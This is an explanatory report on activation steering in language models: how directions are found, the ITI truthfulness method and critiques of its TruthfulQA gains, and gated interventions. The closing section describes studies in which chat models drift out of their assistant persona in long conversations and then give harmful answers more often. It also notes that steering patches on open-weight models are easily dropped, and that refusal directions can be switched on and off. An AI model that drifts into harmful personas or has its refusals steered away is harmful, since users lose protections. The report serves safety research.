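# Risks and benefits of inference-time interventions on specific model components

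## What is an inference-time intervention, and which parts of a model does it change?

An inference-time intervention changes the intermediate results that a language model computes during inference, which means while the trained model is running. The model computes these results afresh for every text. The intervention does not change the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that are set in training and determine how the model predicts the next word. Researchers also call this steering, and they have used it to try to make models more truthful, less toxic, or more or less ready to refuse a request.

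### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies as standard for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a small model the list may have a few hundred entries, in a large one tens of thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total for a token is its residual stream:

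residual stream after layer ℓ = the token's starting vector + everything layers 1 to ℓ have added

After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. Whatever a layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Whatever a researcher adds persists in the same way, so a change at a single layer can affect the whole answer.

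Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. In a sentence where "she" refers to "Mary", a head might carry information about Mary to the position of "she". Each head works in its own small space, often 64 or 128 numbers wide, before its output is added to the stream. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MLPs often transform what is already in the stream or supply stored facts.

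An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token. It can be the residual stream, the output of one attention head or the output of an MLP. People have intervened on all three, but they usually choose the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) chose heads in *Inference-Time Intervention* because a single head is a narrower target. The next section describes their method, ITI.

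### Properties as directions

A single coordinate of the residual stream seldom means anything by itself, because rotating the axes and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector v, here always of length 1, and the dot product h·v (the projection) measures how far an activation h extends along it.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that some human concepts correspond to directions in this sense. For such a concept, the projection onto its direction v roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of v pushes the output towards it. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. They also caution that finding a direction that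 turns refusals on and off, a common test case, does not show that it is the only way the model represents refusal.

Directions can also interfere with each other. Under a second conjecture, the superposition hypothesis, a model encodes more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The directions for these concepts cannot all be at right angles, so many overlap slightly. If two directions have a dot product of 0.1, adding 10 units of one also adds 1 unit of the other. Superposition remains unproven in large models, but if it holds, it is one reason why steering one behaviour might disturb another.

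### Three ways to find a direction

In the simplest method for finding a direction, a researcher runs texts with and without a property through the model and records each text's activation at a chosen layer and token. The direction is the average activation for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it. When this direction is added to activations, it is called a steering vector.

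A second method trains a probe, a simple classifier, on the same recordings. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and sums the results. Training adjusts the weights so that the sum tends to be higher when the property is present. The weights form a vector the same size as the activation, so they too can serve as a direction.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from many directions, called features, using only a few for each token. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 16,384 features for a Google model. After training, people inspect the texts on which a feature is active, decide what it stands for, and steer with its direction.

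These methods can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is a text's sentiment plus its length, and the second is its length alone. The best probe for sentiment subtracts the second number from the first to cancel out length, so its direction is (1, −1). But if length is unrelated to sentiment, happy and unhappy texts differ on average only in the first number, so the difference between their averages has the direction (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction to raise sentiment therefore also lowers the length signal.

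Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the general form of the direction that best separates the two groups. Under standard assumptions, it is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the two averages and Σ is the covariance within each group, a matrix recording how much the numbers in the activations vary and which ones vary together. This direction coincides with Δμ only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in every direction.

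Even the difference between averages may have no effect on behaviour. A model can carry information that a probe can detect but that does not affect the output, because no later layer uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal. Tiwari and colleagues apply this idea to the features a single probe weighs, some of which may affect only the probe's score. One possible remedy, from *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), is to train the probe only within directions that have a large effect on later computation.

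Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses. It shows that information is present in an activation, but researchers have to change the activation and observe the output to learn whether the model uses that information.

### Adding, removing, setting a floor

Most of the interventions in this report come down to one of three formulas.

Addition changes the activation h to **h + αv**, where v is a direction and α is the strength. The strength sets how far the activation moves, and a negative value moves it the opposite way. Researchers measure strength in different units. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, multiply the raw difference between two activations; Li and colleagues count in standard deviations along the direction; Sadeghi and Becker scale by the length of h. A strength of 5 can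 therefore move the activation by different amounts in different papers.

Ablation removes a direction v from an activation h by computing h − (h·v)v, which leaves no component along v. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies it at every layer and every token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does the same at all 80 layers of a model and explains that ablating at one layer is not enough because later layers can write the component back. Researchers also use "ablation" to mean setting a whole head's output to zero or to its average, or subtracting the contribution of one sparse-autoencoder feature.

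The formula **h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)** sets a floor of τ on the projection of h onto v. If the projection is already at or above τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Replacing the minimum with a maximum sets a ceiling instead. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call this kind of limit "capping" in *The Assistant Axis* and use it as a safety measure, which a later section discusses.

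For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding v with a strength of 3 gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4). Ablation subtracts 2v, or (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). With a floor of τ = 3, the projection is 1 too low, so the formula adds v once and gives (2.6, 1.8). The table compares this token with another whose projection starts at 4.

| Operation | First token | Projection | Other token | Projection |
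|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |
| Addition, α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Floor, τ = 3 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |

Addition shifts both tokens by the same amount, including the one that already had a large component along v. The floor leaves that token unchanged. Ablation makes the two tokens identical, because they differed only along v, so later computations can no longer use that difference. In every row, the part of the activation perpendicular to v, which is (0.8, −0.6), is unchanged. This protects other properties only to the extent that their directions are perpendicular to v.

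Evaluating an intervention therefore requires measuring both its efficacy, which is how much it changes the behaviour it targets, and its side effects, which are any changes to other behaviours or abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores both over a range of strengths, because a comparison at one setting can make a method look better only because it intervenes more strongly. Sadeghi and Becker address the same problem by holding the side effect constant. They measure how much each intervention changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compare directions only where that change is equal.

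### From plug-and-play control to activation addition

Turner and colleagues trace the idea to the discovery that adding and subtracting word vectors can solve analogies, and to later work on image generators. By 2016, researchers could make a generated face smile by shifting the network's internal vector along one direction.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early version for transformer text. The method attached a small classifier to OpenAI's GPT-2 without retraining GPT-2. Before each new token, the classifier scored how well the text fitted a wanted topic or sentiment. The method then worked backwards through the network to find which change in the activations would raise the score, made that change, and ran the model forward again. It typically made three to ten such updates per token. Raising the score alone would have produced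 gibberish, so the method also kept the predictions close to those of the unmodified model. The strength of the intervention was adjustable, and setting it to zero restored the original model.

The backward computation was slow. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues searched for reusable steering vectors in a frozen model, but each new vector still needed its own round of optimisation. Turner and colleagues removed that step in 2023 with activation addition. They ran a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the residual stream while the model processed a user's prompt. Li and colleagues independently developed ITI the same year. In 2025 *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, by Wehner,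 Abdelnabi and colleagues, surveyed more than 130 papers.

### How it differs from prompting, fine-tuning and filtering

Prompting requires the least access to a model, since anyone who can type to it can instruct it, and deleting the instruction undoes the change. But Yang and colleagues point out that a prompt offers no way to turn a behaviour up by degrees. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, as a reason to try interventions, that prompts may be unable to produce some combinations of abilities. A model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have no prompt that yields eloquent mathematics, because its training text never combined the two, whereas an intervention might bring out both at once.

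Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples. It requires access to the weights, a suitable dataset and enough computing power to update the model. The developer can undo it by restoring a saved copy of the model, or by removing the extra module if the training only adjusted a small one.

An output filter works on finished text. It needs a classifier but no access to the model's internals, and an operator can switch it off. Dathathri and colleagues also used their classifier this way, generating several passages and keeping the one that scored best. The drawback is that the model has to write the rejected passages too.

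The main practical restriction on an inference-time intervention is that it needs access to the model's activations. The model's developer has this access, and so does anyone running a model with downloadable weights. A customer who only sends text to a hosted model does not, unless the provider offers steering as a service. Activation addition can work from a single pair of prompts, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually takes less data than fine-tuning and can be combined with prompting. Applying a steering vector takes little more computation than an addition at each token. Wehner and colleagues stress that an operator can switch the intervention on or off, or change its strength, for each request.

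Some inference-time interventions could instead be made by editing the model's weights. Turner and colleagues compare their vectors to "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output, so a developer who wants to add the same vector at every token could write it into the model as a bias and get the same results.

An intervention that stays on in a deployed system is a patch. Patches are easy to remove, which is convenient for the operator, but they offer little protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. A change made by fine-tuning is stored in the weights, so it is included in the download.

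## How does shifting attention heads make answers more truthful, and by how much?

Li and colleagues designed ITI for cases where a model gives a wrong answer even though its activations contain information that points to the right one. In 2023 they tested it on LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter open-weight model, and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca's score on a truthfulness benchmark doubled. Later reruns found much smaller gains, and critics have since found flaws in the benchmark that affect how to interpret all of these numbers.

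### The benchmark

The benchmark is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. For example, some people believe that walking under a ladder brings bad luck, and a model trained to imitate human text may repeat this. The best model in the paper was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

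Each question comes with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers. Li and colleagues joined each answer to its question, producing 5,918 pairs labeled true or false.

### From 1,024 probes to 48 shifts

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so 1,024 heads in all. ITI chooses among them and then shifts the chosen ones:

1. Run every question-answer pair through the model and record each head's output at the last token. The output is a vector of 128 numbers, taken before the model converts it to the width of the residual stream.
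2. Train one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs. The probe outputs a probability that the answer is true.
3. Measure each probe's accuracy on the remaining fifth, the validation set. Many heads score about 50%, which is what guessing would give. The best one, the 18th head in layer 14, reaches 83.3%.
4. Rank the heads by this accuracy and keep the top K.
5. For each kept head, subtract the average activation for false answers from the average for true answers. The result, scaled to length 1, is the head's direction θ.
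6. While the model writes its answer, replace each kept head's output h with **h + ασθ**, and repeat this for every new token.

In the formula, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, a measure of how much they normally vary in that direction. The strength α is the same for all heads. If α is 15, the intervention moves the output of a head with a σ of 0.2 by 3 units along θ, and the output of a head with a σ of 0.4 by 6 units.

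ITI shifts the chosen heads by fifteen standard deviations, which is well outside their usual range. In a bell-shaped distribution, nearly everything lies within three standard deviations of the average. The model can still write normal sentences, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because a single head has little influence on fluency or basic knowledge. When they shifted heads in random directions at a strength of 20, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

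ITI's developers had no theory for choosing K and α, so they tried a range of values on LLaMA-7B. They used 5% of the questions to find heads and directions and another 5% to compare settings, 81 questions in total. They chose K = 48 and α = 15 after weighing several scores, including how far the model's ordinary predictions had drifted. Researchers still reuse these values. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) applies ITI to Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model in which only 8 layers have full attention. It selects 6 of the 128 candidate heads in those layers, the same 4.7% as 48 out of 1,024, and keeps α at 15.

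The gain depended heavily on the direction of the shift. Li and colleagues compared four directions on LLaMA-7B, each at its own best strength, by the share of answers that were both true and informative. That share was 30.5% without intervention, 31.2% with random directions, 33.4% with directions from contrast-consistent search (a method that looks for truth-related directions without using labels), 34.8% with the probes' weights, and 42.3% with the differences between averages. The probes' weights best separated true from false answers, but shifting along them helped less than shifting along the differences between averages. This fits the earlier point that a probe's weights can include corrections for unrelated properties.

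### Storing the shift in the weights

As with activation addition, a developer can write ITI's shift into the model as a bias, because it is the same at every token. Each head's output passes through a matrix Q, which converts its 128 numbers into a vector as wide as the residual stream. Multiplying by a matrix distributes over addition:

Q(h + ασθ) = Qh + ασQθ

The first term on the right is what the head would have contributed anyway. The second contains only fixed quantities. The layer adds up the contributions of all its heads, so the total effect of ITI on a layer is one constant vector:

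b = α × (the sum of σQθ over the kept heads in that layer)

Setting the bias of the layer's attention output to b therefore builds the intervention into the weights. The extra computation at run time is one vector addition per layer, however many heads ITI shifts. Li and colleagues have published a version of LLaMA-2-7B edited this way, so anyone who downloads it gets the intervention too. A gated intervention can't be stored as a constant because its shift depends on the activations.

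### The 2023 results

In the main test, the models wrote their own answers. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, known as GPT-judge, then classified each answer, one as true or false and the other as informative or not. Li and colleagues multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones so that a model couldn't score well by always replying "I have no comment", which counts as true but isn't informative.

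A second test used multiple choice. Researchers computed the probability the model assigned to each reference answer, without showing it a list of options, and gave it a point if the most probable answer was true.

Two further numbers show how much the intervention changed the model on ordinary web text. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If it rises, the model has become worse at predicting text. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's predictions with and without the intervention:

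KL = Σ p_after × log(p_after / p_before), summed over all possible next tokens

The divergence is zero if the intervention leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. If a model gave two tokens a 50% probability each and the intervention changed these to 90% and 10%, the divergence would be 0.37.

The first comparison gave each method 5% of the TruthfulQA questions to learn from. Few-shot prompting here means putting worked examples from the benchmark before the question.

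| LLaMA-7B | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% | – | – |
| Few-shot prompting + ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% | – | – |

ITI raised the main score by 13 points, but plain prompting raised it by 19. Adding ITI to the prompt raised the score by less than 2 more points, so ITI had little benefit on this model when the longer prompt could be used.

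The share of informative answers (the first column divided by the second) fell from about 97% to 89% under ITI, so part of the rise in truthfulness came from answers that avoided the question. The cross-entropy figures mean that the probability the model typically gave the correct next token on web text (the geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms) fell from about 11.5% to 8.4%.

Multiple-choice accuracy hardly moved, from 25.7% to 25.9%, even though written answers changed a lot. The multiple-choice test measures which reference answer the model ranks as most likely, but the model may be unlikely to write any of them. ITI can then change what the model writes without changing which reference answer ranks first. When Li and colleagues used half of the questions to find directions and raised α to 20, multiple-choice accuracy rose to 28.8%.

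The gains on the instruction-tuned models were larger. Li and colleagues built the intervention on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Alpaca's true-and-informative score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and almost all of its answers remained informative. Vicuna's score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Its share of true answers rose even more, from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its informative share fell. Dividing the score by the share of true answers gives a drop from about 93% to 84%. Both models also drifted more, with cross-entropy rising from 2.56 to 2.92 for Alpaca and from 2.63 to 3.36 for Vicuna. Their KL divergences were 0.61 and 1.41, respectively.

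ITI helped in most question categories, and no single category accounted for the overall gain. In the published answers to 22 questions about superstitions, 8 changed from false to true and none changed from true to false. For example, with ITI the model denied any link between blood type and success as a chief executive. ITI helped less with the 17 questions about weather, where 5 answers became true, 1 became false and 10 stayed false, including the claim that it never stops snowing in Antarctica.

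GPT-judge sometimes rated poor answers as true. When asked about winters in London and New York, the model with ITI answered that they were similar. This reply is listed as having changed from false to true, although the reference answer says New York is colder and snowier. Another reply is listed the same way, although it gives Seattle's yearly rainfall when the question was which cities get more rain than Seattle. Li and colleagues compared GPT-judge's ratings with those of a person who did not know which answers came from ITI. They found that GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but its errors did not favour either version of the model.

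### Strength, and the growth of "I have no comment"

As the intervention strength α increases, the true-and-informative score rises and then falls. Few answers change at low strength. At high strength, more answers are true, but a growing share of them are "I have no comment", so the product of truthfulness and informativeness falls.

The phrase "I have no comment" comes from the standard TruthfulQA prompt, which Li and colleagues put before every question. The prompt instructs the model to give that reply unless it is completely certain, and includes an example where the question asks for the square root of banana. Part of ITI's effect at high strength may therefore be that the model follows this instruction more often. With a different prompt, the same shift might produce another kind of evasion, or more wrong answers.

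Li and colleagues advise users who are very worried about false answers to raise the strength, α, and those who also need helpful answers to find a compromise by trial and error. They do not name a best strength for all uses.

### Why not shift every head?

Shifting all 1,024 heads worked less well than shifting the 48 selected heads. The score reached 35.4%, compared with 42.3%, and the best strength was only 5. This is plausibly because most heads have little to do with truthfulness, so their directions are largely noise, which limits how strongly they can be shifted before the text gets worse.

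Li and colleagues also tried shifting individual numbers in the heads' outputs instead of whole heads. They trained one large probe on the outputs of all heads together, which was slightly more accurate than the best single-head probe (84.4% against 83.3%), and shifted the numbers with the largest weights. With this method, 55.3% of answers were true, compared with 45.1% for ITI. But only about 71% were informative and cross-entropy rose to 4.01, so shifting whole heads preserved more of the model's original behavior.

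### Transfer to other questions

To test whether an intervention built from TruthfulQA also works on other questions, Li and colleagues applied the same directions and settings, without further tuning, to three other datasets. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, TriviaQA contains questions by trivia enthusiasts, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The first two include only correct answers, so GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question. The tested model scored a point if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one.

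| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 46.6% | 89.6% | 35.7% |
| LLaMA-7B + ITI | 51.3% | 91.1% | 40.2% |

Accuracy rose on all three tests. This is the 2023 paper's best evidence that ITI does more than fit one benchmark, but it is modest. Natural Questions had two candidate answers, so guessing would score 50%, and ITI moved the model from slightly below that to slightly above it. Li and colleagues describe the improvement on MMLU as the stronger one and suggest that its questions resemble those of TruthfulQA. The MMLU gain was larger only relative to the starting score, since the gain on Natural Questions was slightly larger in percentage points. All three tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they don't measure whether the model writes truer answers to a user.

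### What does a higher TruthfulQA score mean?

TruthfulQA covers only one part of truthfulness, resistance to common misconceptions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A model could do well on it and still invent citations or get a calculation wrong.

The way the benchmark tests that one part also has problems. Its original multiple-choice version pairs one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones, and many evaluators show the model the whole list. Alex Turner, whose work on activation addition the previous section described, showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a simple decision procedure could in theory get 79.6% right without seeing the question. If two options are paraphrases, neither can be the only correct one, and the option that differs from the rest is often the answer.

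The benchmark's makers responded with a new version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). It gives each question one correct and one incorrect answer, similar in format and length where possible. Models performed much the same on both versions, so Evans and colleagues concluded that earlier results were probably valid. Nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list, which they took as a sign that the extra options had not been giving clues to the correct answer. However, having only two options also makes guessing easier, which weakens that argument.

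This dispute matters little for ITI, because the main 2023 scores came from written answers, and Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test never showed the model the options side by side.

A later criticism is more relevant because it concerns the wording of the answers from which ITI takes its directions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited the new two-answer version. They trained a simple classifier on only six surface features of each answer, such as length, hedging and number of negations. The classifier distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. Negation was the strongest cue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

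Namjoo and colleagues also cite a language model that was fine-tuned to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and got 83% right. That result is harder to interpret than the one based on six counts of surface features, which can't be used to work out the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that a capable model can sometimes infer the question from the answers and then answer it properly, which isn't really cheating.

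The cues also affect probes. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using TruthfulQA answers, and tested them on 131 new "reversed" pairs, in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and extra length. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs, far worse than guessing, but in 63.4% of another 131 pairs written without regard to the cues. Training it on a cleaned set of 476 TruthfulQA pairs raised its accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45.0%. Classifiers for some of the other models did much better, and one was right on 63.4% of the reversed pairs even when trained on uncleaned data.

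This weakens one argument for ITI. Li and colleagues reported that probe accuracy on LLaMA-7B was 40% higher than the accuracy of the model's written answers, and took this as a sign that the model contained knowledge it did not express. But a probe choosing between true and false gets 50% by guessing, while a model writing a free answer has no comparable baseline from guessing. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from how the answers are worded. The 68.9% figure doesn't apply exactly, because ITI used more reference answers per question than the two-answer version does.

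It also suggests that the gain may come partly from more frequent denials. ITI's direction is a difference between averages, so if true answers contain more denials, the direction probably includes some push towards denial. On a benchmark about misconceptions, denying the premise is usually correct, so a model that said "no" more often would score higher. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) similarly argue in *Steering by Influence* that averages in general mix the intended concept with noise and unrelated concepts. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) tried to separate truth from style by using pairs of answers that matched in style and length and differed only in truth. Even so, some of the heads that its probes picked for truth were also picked for style.

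Denial is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since ITI also improved the ranking of answers on three benchmarks that are not about misconceptions. Building ITI's directions from the 476 cleaned pairs and testing them on questions where the true answer is a plain "yes" would show more clearly how much of the improvement comes from denial.

### Later tests of ITI

The 2023 scores are out of date. LLaMA-7B is several generations old, and by January 2025 the strongest model that Evans and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on the two-answer version. Exact replication has also become difficult because, as *HalluLens* (2025) notes, the original judge model has been deprecated. Later studies use other judges, so their absolute scores aren't comparable with those from 2023, and the gain within each study is more informative.

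*Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, So and colleagues, 2025) reran ITI with the original settings and two fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models as judges. The table compares its true-and-informative scores with those from 2023. Both columns come from tests that split the questions in half.

| Model | Li and colleagues (2023) | KL | Jiang and colleagues (2025) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 42.3% | 0.27 | 21.2% → 26.5% | 0.07 |
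| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 0.61 | 30.4% → 37.7% | 0.14 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 1.41 | 38.2% → 49.3% | 0.26 |

In the rerun, ITI helped each time, but at most half as much as it had originally. Alpaca's gain shrank from 33 points to 7. The change of judge may account for some of this, but not for the smaller KL divergences, which don't depend on a judge and were at most about a quarter of the original ones. So the intervention was weaker in the rerun, for reasons that are not clear. On newer models, the gains were about 3 points for Llama-3-8B and 5 for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

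Few-shot prompting again beat ITI on LLaMA-7B, scoring 36.1% against ITI's 26.5%. On the Llama 2 chat model the two scored about the same, at 56.0% and 57.0%, and combining them did not improve the result further.

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports an even smaller effect from ITI on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. GPT-5.1 rated every answer for truthfulness and informativeness. ITI raised the truthfulness rating from 56.4% to 57.6% and the informativeness rating from 25.6% to 27.8%. Users could easily miss a truthfulness gain of about one point.

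The paper's own method, TruthProbe, scales each head's contribution up or down according to how accurate its probe was, instead of adding a vector. On TruthfulQA it left truthfulness roughly unchanged and made answers somewhat more informative. It did better on HaluEval, a benchmark of invented answers, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 27.7% to 35.0%. But the probes were also trained on HaluEval, and Namjoo and colleagues found that invented answers in its question-answering part average 11.2 words while correct ones average 2.3, so some of TruthProbe's "truthful" heads may respond to length.

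### Are these the right heads?

Several newer methods achieve larger gains by choosing heads differently. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simple probe with a small network for each head, which compresses the head's output into a short code. It ranks heads by how well these codes separate truthful from untruthful answers, and shifts the higher-ranked heads more strongly. Across the models tested, it improved on ITI by an average of 20% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 40% to 48%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads it selected hardly overlapped with the 48 that ITI would have chosen.

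Picking heads one by one is evidently not essential. Jiang and colleagues shift all the heads in a single layer, using a trained function that moves activations towards the region where those of true answers lie. Their method raised LLaMA-7B's score from 21.2% to 31.5%, about twice the gain of ITI in the same test, with almost the same KL divergence.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether the heads that ITI picks are special. They used Alpaca and shifted 16 heads instead of 48. With ITI's own shifts, the selected heads clearly beat randomly chosen ones, which often had no noticeable effect. When they replaced ITI's shifts with changes optimised to favour true answers, the random heads did about as well as the selected ones. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the larger sets, and none of the five had high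 probe accuracy.

This undercuts the idea that truthfulness is located in the heads with the best probes. Wang and Veitch suggest that those heads may look special partly because ITI uses the same activations to choose a head and to calculate its shift. When a head's probe is poor, the estimated direction is poor too, so the shift has little effect even if a better shift at the same head would have worked.

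Other work supports the view that attention heads are a good place to intervene. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which converts steering vectors into edits of individual components, got larger gains in truthfulness from editing attention heads than from editing MLPs. In several models, most of the useful edits suppressed a head. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that switching off the heads that contributed most to false answers usually made the answers correct. ITI isn't designed to find such heads, because it ranks heads by how well a probe can classify their output and doesn't test what happens when they are changed.

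Ranking heads by probe accuracy fails when the classification is too easy. *RealControlBench* (2026) includes a task that requires the model to end its reply in a fixed way. Probes on 650 heads separated the examples perfectly, so ITI picked 48 of those heads by an arbitrary tie-break, and it succeeded on 0.0% of the test cases. The paper proposes using harder examples for the probes and choosing heads by how shifting them affects answers to held-out questions.

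## Can an intervention keep a model safe while acting only when needed?

ITI adds the same vector at every token, including tokens that need no correction. This is a serious weakness in a safety measure, because most requests are harmless.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) shows that steering can disrupt unrelated text. The researchers used bananas as a stand-in for offensive material and built directions from 32 sentences about bananas and 32 refusals to shift a model away from the topic. Given the opening of a story about an old man with two sons, the shifted model continued with computer code, both with ITI and with a plain steering vector. Neither method reliably kept the model off the topic, since it still wrote about bananas when the prompt mentioned a monkey that loves them.

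Applying the same steering strength to every token causes problems because their activations differ to begin with. A shift large enough to correct the worst activations pushes those that were already fine far outside their usual range. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, saw this overshoot at virtually every token when they added a constant vector.

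A gated intervention checks whether an activation needs correcting and changes it only if it does. Capping is a simple case. It acts only when the activation is below a set floor, and it raises the activation just to that floor.

### The Assistant Axis

The capping study by Lu and colleagues, published in January 2026, makes the best case so far for this kind of safety measure. It starts from the idea that a chat model normally plays one character, a helpful assistant, and sometimes slips into others. To find a direction for this, they took five steps:

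1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, write a list of 275 roles (such as editor, jester and ghost), five system prompts for each role, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation.
2. Have the model answer every question under every prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role. Collect another 1,200 answers from the model as its normal self.
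3. Use a second model to label the answers, and discard those that don't take on the role.
4. Average the residual stream over all tokens of the remaining answers, which gives one vector per role.
5. Subtract the average of the role vectors from the average for the normal answers.

The result is the Assistant Axis, and each layer has its own. A high projection means that the model's activations resemble those of its usual character. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without labeling which answers were normal. In all three models they studied, this direction was similar to the axis (a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means identical). The characters therefore seem to differ inside the model mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

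Other axes are still possible. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant and role-play activations but uses it only for measurement. Lu and colleagues think a single linear direction probably misses part of what makes up the assistant.

They then measured how models move along the axis during a conversation. A second model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character when coding, and mostly did when helping with writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, all three models drifted well away from it. The user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well (it explained 53% to 77% of the variation) but did not predict well how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Drift therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just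 written, and practical questions can reverse it.

Drift makes harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations with the model in various roles and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Close to the assistant end, harmful answers were very rare. But distance did not reliably show which characters were dangerous. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave far more harmful answers than distance alone would predict.

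Models may be less stable when coding than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long programming sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they presented themselves. A single corrective "anchor" largely restored the usual tone, but on one test of following format rules it did no better than a placebo with the same structure.

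### Capping the drift

Capping raises any projection on the axis that has fallen below a floor. Lu and colleagues found that capping had a useful effect only when applied at several neighbouring layers at once. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the recorded projections, and bands of layers of different widths and depths. The best settings used the 25th percentile, with 8 layers in Qwen 3 32B (layers 46 to 53 of 64) and 16 layers in Llama 3.3 70B (layers 56 to 71 of 80).

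The 25th percentile is reportedly close to the assistant's own average. If so, many ordinary answers also fall below the floor and are pushed, though usually only slightly. Capping at this level is more selective than a constant shift, but it still acts when nothing has gone wrong.

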